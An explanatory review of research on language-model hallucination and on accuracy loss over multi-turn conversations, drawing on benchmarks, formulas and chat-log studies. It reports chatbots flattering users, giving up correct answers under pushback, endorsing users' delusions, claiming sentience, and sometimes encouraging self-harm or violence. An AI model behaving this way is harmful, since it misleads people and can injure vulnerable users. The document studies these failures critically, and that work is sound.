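Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models and all possible inputs, starting from 0. Then they construct f, the function that gives the correct output for each input, so that the correct output for input n differs from what model n produces. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they make the correct output for input n differ from the outputs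 of models 0 through n. The list can include every state of every current language model, so better data or a new architecture doesn't prevent these errors.

The proof is less worrying than its conclusion sounds. It constructs f specifically to contradict the models, and gives no reason to think that birthdays or drug doses behave like f. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong very rarely. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a billion characters, but nobody types them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, with a single f on which every model fails infinitely often, though its title indicates that this need not matter in practice.

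The most important weakness is the definition. Since f(s) is the only correct output for an input s, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else. For example, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) asks a model for a grammatical sentence that the model can't generate, and treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. That may be fair as a measure of competence, but a model that refuses hasn't stated anything false.

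Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Xu and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods.

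The counterexample is nearly useless as a chatbot, though. The practical problem is how many good answers a developer must give up to avoid a bad one. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Likely text and familiar names

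These theorems don't explain why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) looks for an explanation in next-word prediction. On this account, a model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

One such task is rot-13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding it requires no knowledge of the world. But if the decoded sentence should be "She rode the house", a model that favours likely text may write "horse" instead. The wrong sentence reads better than the right one, which helps explain why fluency isn't a reliable sign of truth. The paper also concludes that it is remarkable for a system trained to predict words to decode rot-13 at all. The paper predates reasoning models, and no known study has repeated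 its full set of tests on 2026 models.

Anthropic reported a more specific mechanism in 2025, after tracing the computations inside one of its Claude models. Some of the model's internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) lead it to say by default that it doesn't know. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default. This works well when the model also knows the fact in question. If it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact, the default may still be suppressed, and the model makes something up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiarity, the model invented facts about a person it didn't know, which is evidence that these features cause the behaviour.

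This mechanism could explain why three chatbots gave wrong answers about Kalai's dissertation. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for its title, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Each gave a different title and year, all wrong. Kalai has published many papers, so the models had probably seen his name often and the title of his dissertation rarely. But nobody looked inside the models in this case, so the explanation is a guess.

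The mechanism also suggests that models are more likely to state falsehoods about half-familiar subjects than about unknown ones. The rare-fact theorem doesn't distinguish between them because it describes base models, which haven't yet learned to decline to answer. Tracing the mechanism in one model doesn't show how common it is in others.

### How often current models hallucinate

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions asked and on the denominator used. The SimpleQA results from February 2026 show how much the choice of denominator matters. The table covers each model's answers without the safeguard or a stated penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published, and all figures are approximate.

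| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers because it could answer the most questions correctly, but when it couldn't, it almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 could answer far fewer correctly and declined much more often. Both models date from 2025.

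The best-known figures for newer models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of about 6,000 questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the hallucination rate as in the last column of the table. The test's main index adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can achieve such a low rate without much knowledge, but it must decline nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

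GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44 points. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index still follows its 2025 definition, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, the same answers would score slightly below zero, less than a model would get for declining every question.

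## Why do models do worse as a conversation goes on?

A model can fail at a task in conversation even when it can do the same task from a single message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks both ways in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and all of them did worse when the information arrived over several turns.

### One task told in pieces

The researchers took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay will need to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every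 15 minutes. A model that answers before it reads about the melting will probably say three hours, and then it has to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that information was missing. On most tasks, the conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal. A model could therefore make several attempts in a conversation, but only one when it received the whole instruction at once.

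The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other software, solving school mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. With 600 instructions and ten runs of each, the experiment produced over 200,000 conversations.

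On average, the models scored 39% lower in conversation. Some drops were much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called other software correctly 95% of the time when it had the whole instruction, but 33% in conversation. The two reasoning models lost about as much as the others.

When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so splitting the instructions hadn't simply garbled them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even in conversations of only two turns. But scores didn't drop in translation, where each turn added two German sentences for the model to put into English. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Extra turns seem to do the most harm when they change what the model should have written in earlier turns.

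### Less able or less reliable?

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some problems at all, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N times, scored each run from 0 to 100, and computed three numbers from the scores S:

average = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

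Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. The researchers then averaged these numbers over all instructions. Their worked example has ten instructions with ten runs each, and every run either succeeds (100) or fails (0):

| Setting | Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | Nine instructions always succeed, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
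| Conversation, lower aptitude | Six always succeed, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation, lower reliability | Three succeed in 6 runs, six in 7 runs, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation, both | Three always succeed, five succeed in 6 runs, two always fail | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper gives 60 as the last number, but five instructions with a gap of 100 and five with no gap average 50.)

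The actual results were closest to the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, the best and worst conversations were about 50 points apart. So in most cases the models could still do the task, but didn't do it in every run.

Unreliability can rise simply because a model succeeds less often, even if conversation adds no special kind of randomness. Suppose a model's chance of success on a pass/fail task drops from 98% to 60%. Ten runs will now almost always include several successes and several failures, so aptitude stays at 100 while unreliability rises from near 0 to near 100.

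Reducing randomness in the model's choice of tokens helped little in conversation. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on whole instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation. It remained around 30 even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. Commercial models aren't perfectly repeatable at this setting, and one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

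Laban and colleagues also tried reminders. When each user message repeated everything the user had revealed so far, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3. When only a final message restated all the pieces, it rose to 76.6, well below the 93.0 it reached when given the whole instruction at once. A real system can't easily use the better method, because it doesn't know which message will be the last. The researchers recommend that users ask the model to list everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that list.

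### Reasoning inside a dialogue

Conversation can lower a model's accuracy even when it has no earlier answer to revise. For *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) wrote 800 questions about travel, such as the total price of a group's train tickets or the shortest walk between several museums. Each question had two versions. In the isolated version, the model received the question with the data it needed, such as a list of trains. In the dialogue version, the same data appeared in a conversation the researchers had prepared, including the assistant's earlier turns, and the model answered only the last message. There, the instructions also told the model to act as a travel assistant and described tools for searching and booking.

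Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated questions. They did substantially worse in dialogue, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped significantly. In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, which is at 19:57. In isolation, the model correctly chose the 17:59. In dialogue, it chose the 19:59, gave the sunset time as 9:20 pm, and gave the train's arrival time as 9:27 pm, which is after even the incorrect sunset time.

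The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Spreading an isolated question over several turns lowered the scores, and merging a dialogue into one message raised them. Removing the tools often raised scores too, although it's unclear whether this was because the model had fewer tasks or less text to process. About half of the models also did worse on isolated questions when told to act as a travel assistant.

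Models may do worse in dialogue partly because of how they write their replies. On isolated questions, they usually worked through the problem before answering. In dialogue, they wrote shorter replies and often gave the answer first and justified it afterwards. Telling them to spend more time reasoning helped some models but didn't make the replies longer. A reasoning model could work through the problem before replying, but Kartáč and colleagues consider such models too slow and expensive for this kind of service.

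### Giving up correct answers

A user can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 17 models with medical exam questions and real case reports. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each later message offers another wrong answer and asks whether the model will keep its answer or switch. The model passes only if it chooses correctly at the start and never switches. Small risks add up quickly under this rule, since a model that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time will get through four choices only 81% of the time.

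On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy was 57.4% when models saw all the options at once and 41.0% when they saw them one by one. But three Qwen 3 models probably inflate this drop. They passed 12.8%, 12.8% and 12.9% of the case reports, close to the 12.5% chance of guessing three coin tosses correctly. Trouble with the test's format is a more likely explanation than three models of different sizes being equally easy to persuade. Without them, the average drop on MedQA shrinks from 16.4 points to about 7.5. GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MedQA and no more than 2.5 on any of the three sets.

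Models were much worse at rejecting every suggestion. In a second test, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should choose "None of the above" and keep to it. This is a form of abstention, though it differs from admitting ignorance. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 69.5% of the MedQA questions but only 49.0% of the case reports. The average for all models on MedQA was 25.0%. Guo and colleagues describe that average as a drop of 32.4 points, but they calculate the drop from accuracy on the ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how much abstention the models lost because of the conversation.

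Never switching answers would be no better, because the user's next suggestion may be right. The researchers therefore also suggested the correct answer to models that had first chosen "None of the above". On the case reports, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of correct suggestions and 20.1% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%. So GPT-4o's acceptance of a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion is right.

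Expressing doubt about a model's answer without suggesting another works well with some models and badly with others. Linguists use "repair" to mean the ways speakers fix trouble in a conversation, such as asking "Are you sure?" Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied repair over four turns: the user's question, the model's answer, the user's challenge, and the model's response to it. They used 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable mathematics problems, with three challenges: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model's specific answer was correct, and suggesting 36, which was always wrong for the solvable problems.

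GPT-4o barely responded to any of them. It kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output changed its answers much more often, correcting 62 to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems but giving up 31 to 43% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but was easier to mislead when it had wrongly tried to answer an unsolvable one. In those cases, it often corrected itself after the first two challenges, but did so only 13% of the time when the user suggested 36 as the answer.

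All five models were also more likely to abandon a correct response to an unsolvable problem than GPT-4o was to abandon a correct sum. The figures for wrong answers to solvable problems are less certain because the better models made few such errors, with Claude making only about 50.

### Answer changes as a chain

Correcting more mistakes can still lower a model's accuracy if it gives up correct answers at the same time. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, describe this with a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Here there are two states, correct and wrong. For example, suppose a model has these chances of moving from one to the other whenever the user says "Think again":

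| Current answer | Next answer correct | Next answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let p_TF be the chance of spoiling a correct answer (0.1 here), p_FT the chance of correcting a wrong one (0.2), and a_i the accuracy at turn i. Then

a_(i+1) = (1 − p_TF) · a_i + p_FT · (1 − a_i)

If the model starts with 90% correct, it has 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 83% correct after one challenge and about 78% after two. Accuracy stops falling when the model spoils as many answers as it corrects, which gives

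long-run accuracy = p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT)

In this case it's 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. A wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a correct one, but accuracy still falls because the model starts with nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

By the same arithmetic, asking "Are you sure?" cut the accuracy of the Llama model above from 95% of the solvable problems to about 57%. The model kept 56.6% of its correct answers and corrected about two thirds of its wrong ones.

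He and colleagues challenged two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, nine times in a row. They used 80% of the questions to estimate the chances of a change, then used those estimates to predict accuracy on the remaining 20%. When the challenge was "Think again" on mathematics problems, the predictions for the tenth turn were off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest. Repeating the question without a challenge changed its accuracy by at most 2.8 points, so the challenges caused most of the drop.

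Under the formula, accuracy can also rise. GPT-4.1-nano got only about 10% right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and gained about 2 points when challenged. He and colleagues suspect that it was switching between guesses, which helps when nearly all the first guesses are wrong.

The long-run predictions need more caution than those for the tenth turn. The chain predicts that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" would eventually reduce Gemini's accuracy on mathematics from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy in ten turns was 36.4%. Reaching 25.8% would take many more repetitions than anyone has tested. The chain also treats all correct answers alike, although a model is probably less likely to abandon a correct answer to an easy sum than a lucky guess.

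### Does the model misread the user?

The transition chain describes how answers change but not why. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model can still do the task the user intended but works on a different one. When a request is incomplete, the model fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiment never objects, so the experiment may overstate how often models fail with real users who do. Laban and colleagues think their experiment understates the problem, because real users also digress and leave out necessary information.

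Liu and colleagues divide success into two parts. If C is the conversation, I a possible intention of the user, and R a response, then

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

A model's success in a conversation depends on how well it carries out a given task and how likely it is to infer that task from the conversation. Suppose it infers the right task 60% of the time and then solves it 90% of the time. It will succeed in 54% of conversations, ignoring lucky answers to the wrong task. Even if it always solved the task after inferring it correctly, it would succeed in only 60%.

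They conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. This is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the simulated user has revealed everything, and models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list.

One proposed remedy is a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The original model then answers this request instead of the conversation. Another program compares a few failed conversations with single messages that worked, then writes rules to guide the mediator in turning one into the other.

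Liu and colleagues tested this on the four pass/fail tasks from Laban and colleagues' experiment, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% when given whole instructions at once (the paper reports 92.7%, which doesn't match its four task scores), 48.5% in conversation, and 72.6% with the mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9% in the same three conditions. Models newer and stronger than the ones Laban and colleagues tested still did much worse in conversation, even when they reasoned before answering.

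The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.2, which Guo and colleagues used in January 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did fail the longest conversations in Saban's collection, but Saban chose those tasks because they were difficult.

### Does the model repeat its earlier answer?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, mainly attribute the decline in performance to the model's own earlier replies. Contextual inertia is their term for a model's tendency to stay with its previous line of reasoning after new information has made it obsolete. In their example, a user in a hurry lowers the budget for a trip. The model keeps its earlier plan to book a car and suggests looking for people to share it, which takes time the user doesn't have.

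They used GPT-4o to rate how similar each final reply was to the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. They also asked GPT-4o to trace wrong final answers to their source. It attributed roughly 70 to 90% of them to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The sample included only problems that the models usually solved when they had all the information, so a lack of ability can't explain many of these errors.

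Laban and colleagues had found similar signs. On the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Early answers may not cause the whole difference, because the two groups can contain different problems. The models' programs also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from instructions given all at once, as if the models had added to their old code instead of starting again.

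Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would from a single message. They first select conversations in which the model does worse than it does with the whole instruction. During reinforcement learning, a reply earns a reward for being correct, plus a second reward:

R_s = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_L)^(1/L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the reply, and p_1 to p_L are the probabilities the original model would give those tokens if it had read the whole instruction in one message. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the reward is 0.6. A reply that makes sense only because of an earlier mistake gets a low reward.

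Chen and colleagues report that this works better than standard fine-tuning, and at least as well as training models to hold back when information is missing. Training on mathematics also improved the models' code. Unlike training models to hold back, the method suits conversations in which the user first gives complete but wrong information and later corrects it.

Inertia explains why an error survives, but not why the model made it. In the snowball problem, the model may first answer three hours because it misreads the problem and assumes that nothing melts. It may then keep this answer because of inertia, even after new information contradicts that assumption.

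### Does the original request fade?

A third explanation is that the model attends less to the user's request as the conversation grows. An attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it reads, so every new turn competes with the earlier ones for that weight. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* uses a similar idea to build a formula to predict harmful replies. Other researchers look inside the network for a drift in the model's persona.

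The most direct evidence in these experiments comes from Laban and colleagues' summary task, in which the user supplied new documents at each turn. After eight turns, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from the last turn, but only 8% each were to those from the second and third. Documents from the first turn were cited more often than those from the middle. This pattern fits a loss of attention to the middle of a conversation better than a gradual loss of attention to its beginning. Even this evidence is indirect, because the researchers counted citations instead of measuring attention inside the models.

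Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini either a summary of the conversation or facts retrieved by Mem0, a program that stores what a user has said. Neither helped much, although such reminders should solve most of the problem if forgetting were the main cause. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues propose condensing the history automatically in the background, which also saves computing time.

### Comparing the remedies

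Both Laban and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks, so most of the remedies can be compared on one model. The 2025 column shows average scores from Laban and colleagues, and the 2026 column shows those from Liu and colleagues. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Liu and colleagues changed the order of the pieces and left out a few problems.

| What GPT-4o-mini receives | 2025 | 2026 |
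|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction in one message | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | – |
| The pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| The same, with a summary | – | 54.7 |
| The same, with facts from Mem0 | – | 56.5 |
| The same, with earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | – |
| The same, with all the pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | – |
| Only the mediator's rewritten request | – | 73.9 |

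Restating all the pieces of the request at the end raises scores by 16 points. The model's earlier answers are still in the context, so inertia can't explain the improvement. Misreading can explain it, because a complete request leaves less to guess, and so can fading attention, because the request is now recent. The small gain from Mem0 is evidence against simple forgetting, although Mem0 may also have retrieved the wrong facts. Part of the 16-point gain may come from the extra attempt the model gets.

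The model still scores 18 points lower when the pieces are restated at the end of a conversation than when the same list is given in a new one. Forgetting and an incomplete request don't explain this gap well, because the list is complete and recent in both cases. Only the first context also contains the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers, so the gap is consistent with inertia. For this model, a lack of clarity and the earlier answers seem to do about equal harm.

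The mediator's success is weaker evidence for misreading over inertia than Liu and colleagues suggest. The mediator writes a complete request, but it also removes the earlier answers from what the first model reads. One of its rules is to ignore the assistant's replies. An experiment that passed on the rewritten request together with the old conversation could separate the two effects.

None of the three explanations fits the travel dialogues very well, because the last question is clear, the model has no earlier answer to repeat, and the conversation is short. The model's habit of writing brief, conversational replies is a better explanation. A mediator would help only if its request also led the model to work through the problem before answering.

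### Why training on approval encourages giving way

Sycophancy probably comes partly from preference alignment, the training that makes models pleasant to use. If the people who choose between replies tend to prefer those that agree with them, the training makes models more likely to agree even when the user is wrong. Guo and colleagues, summarising earlier research, name this as a partial cause of sycophancy. Liu and colleagues add that preference alignment often penalises evasive replies. This may also encourage models to guess too early instead of asking what the user wants.

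The experiments on contextual inertia and on giving way to users measure different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the user supplies new facts and the model sticks to earlier reasoning that no longer fits them. In the repair study, the user often expresses doubt without supplying any facts. A model could plausibly keep an old plan that the user hasn't criticised but drop a correct answer when the user questions it.

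The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. In He and colleagues' experiment, "You are wrong" reduced accuracy on mathematics by about 12 points, and "Are you sure?" reduced it by about 5. We would expect this difference in a model trained to please users. But a person might also take a flat contradiction as better evidence of a mistake than a question, so the result doesn't prove that such training is the cause.

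Approval training doesn't make models agree with everything, either. GPT-4o accepted 53% of wrong suggestions on difficult medical cases, but gave up less than 1% of its correct answers to school mathematics problems. It may give way mainly when it's unsure, though the challenges were also worded differently in the two tests. Guo and colleagues tested only models already trained as assistants. Comparing the same model before and after preference alignment would better test whether this training causes it to give way.

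## What do records of real conversations show?

Most experiments on long conversations use simulated users and stop after a few turns. Real users can continue a conversation for months, and they bring their own beliefs and troubles to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their longest conversation has 5,067 messages.

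### Nineteen people who reported harm

The researchers, many of them at Stanford University, found participants through a survey, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. They excluded logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't easily process, or that showed no sign of delusion. This left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o.

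Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involve the idea that the AI is conscious. One participant discussed physics with a chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a screenplay character the chatbot was playing. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

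The team drew up 28 codes to describe the messages, such as "the chatbot endorses a delusion" or "the user expresses isolation". There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team gave each one, along with the three before it, to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

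The team checked 560 of these labels by hand. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time, and most of its errors were false matches. In the 280 messages that the team picked at random, Gemini found the behaviour in question 49 times, while the annotators found it only 25 times. Some of Gemini's shares are therefore probably too high.

By Gemini's count, about 65% of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages, almost twice the share for users (15.5%), and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. These figures are averages across participants, so they aren't dominated by the two people whose logs contain almost half of all the messages.

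The study has no comparison group, so it can't link the constant praise to the delusions; GPT-4o may have praised everyone that much. The logs show that a commercial chatbot can endorse delusions over thousands of messages, but not how many users this happens to, because the researchers chose participants who had been harmed. The logs also contain few medical details. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people about such experiences. According to Moore and colleagues, the interviews support what is in the logs. That makes it less likely that the participants were only playing a role, but doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

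### Before and after a delusional message

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user's message may not have prompted these replies. Romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, so almost any message from those conversations would seem to make a romantic one more likely. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and written more romantic messages.

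Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same set of messages to estimate who influences whom. They assume that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this effect fades. After the influenced speaker has taken n turns, the remaining effect is

influence = β · e^(−λn)

where β is the initial strength and λ the speed at which the effect fades. The model adds up the effects of all earlier delusional messages. It measures them in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of another delusional message.

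The table shows how long the effect of a single message lasts, calculated from the published values of β and λ.

| Influence of | At first | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

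A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but almost four fifths of the effect disappears with each turn the chatbot takes. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect it less at first but for much longer, and their effects add up because there are so many of them. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional reply, compared with 0.24 for the user's.

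This resembles the contextual inertia that Chen and colleagues found in ordinary tasks, where models stuck to their earlier answers. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

They also tried a version of the model in which the chatbot has no influence on the user, and it fitted the data significantly worse. They treat this as evidence of a feedback loop but not proof, which would require deliberately exposing people to delusional chatbots. But if a conversation stays on one topic for 20 messages, delusional messages will follow one another even if neither side influences the other. The labelling may add to the effect, because the classifier reads the three preceding messages, and a delusion in one of them may make it more likely to label the next message delusional.

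(Johnson and Huo, who developed the theory of tipping points, have also run a regression on these logs.)

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

For the most serious messages, Moore and colleagues didn't rely on Gemini alone. Two of them read every user message that it had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 as expressing thoughts of violence against others. They couldn't count messages that Gemini had missed, such as those with euphemisms for suicide. The chatbots responded as follows, and a response can fall into more than one row:

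| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one place, the paper reports that the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but both its chart and Moore and colleagues' online summary give 33.3%. The 17% is probably a mix-up with the share in which it discouraged violence.

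The percentages are uncertain even without this mix-up, because nobody checked all the chatbots' responses by hand. Annotators reviewed ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence and agreed with only three of the labels. They also agreed with only three out of ten for facilitating self-harm and for discouraging violence. Gemini may label replies more accurately when users have expressed violent thoughts, but the annotators didn't check these separately. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the table may mostly show how chatbots responded to a few people.

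### The same conversations with newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might have behaved differently. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying parts of the same logs. It used 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown a behaviour of interest. At each user message, a newer model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 judged. The test then discarded this reply and continued with the original one.

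All the models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had. But so did GPT-4o itself, which had written most of the original replies:

| Model | Delusional content | Romantic or close bond | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

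A large drop on the second run is expected. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies to a message, and researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so. All of the original replies will endorse the delusion, but only about half of the same chatbot's new replies will. The second run of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline than the original logs. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.4 is much safer, but Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro producing delusional content in 64.1% of its replies. Larger and newer models in the same family weren't always better.

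Longer conversation histories made replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional replies also became more common, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already given them, so a model's tendency to repeat itself doesn't fully explain the increase. The extra messages also contain more of the user's beliefs, which may affect the model as much as the length does.

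Replaying a conversation tests whether a model can get out of a delusional spiral that another chatbot helped create, but not whether the new model would have let the conversation get that far. Real products may do worse than the test suggests because they can remember earlier conversations, which the tested models couldn't.

### Faulty conversations about ordinary tasks

Most people don't use chatbots to discuss the consciousness of machines, and their conversations fail in less dramatic ways. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, examined conversations that had come back as faulty from a large Chinese chatbot. The team, from the technology company Tencent and Peking University, identified six recurring mechanisms:

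| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Forgetting a passing remark | The user mentions having a cat. Over 40 turns later, the model recommends lilies, which are toxic to cats. |
| Missing part of an edit | The model changes one step of a recipe, but not the others that the change affects. |
| Using an outdated value | The user raises a price and then changes it back, but the model uses the higher price. |
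| Choosing the wrong object | The user asks about leafy plants that aren't at the front desk, and the model mixes up which ones these are. |
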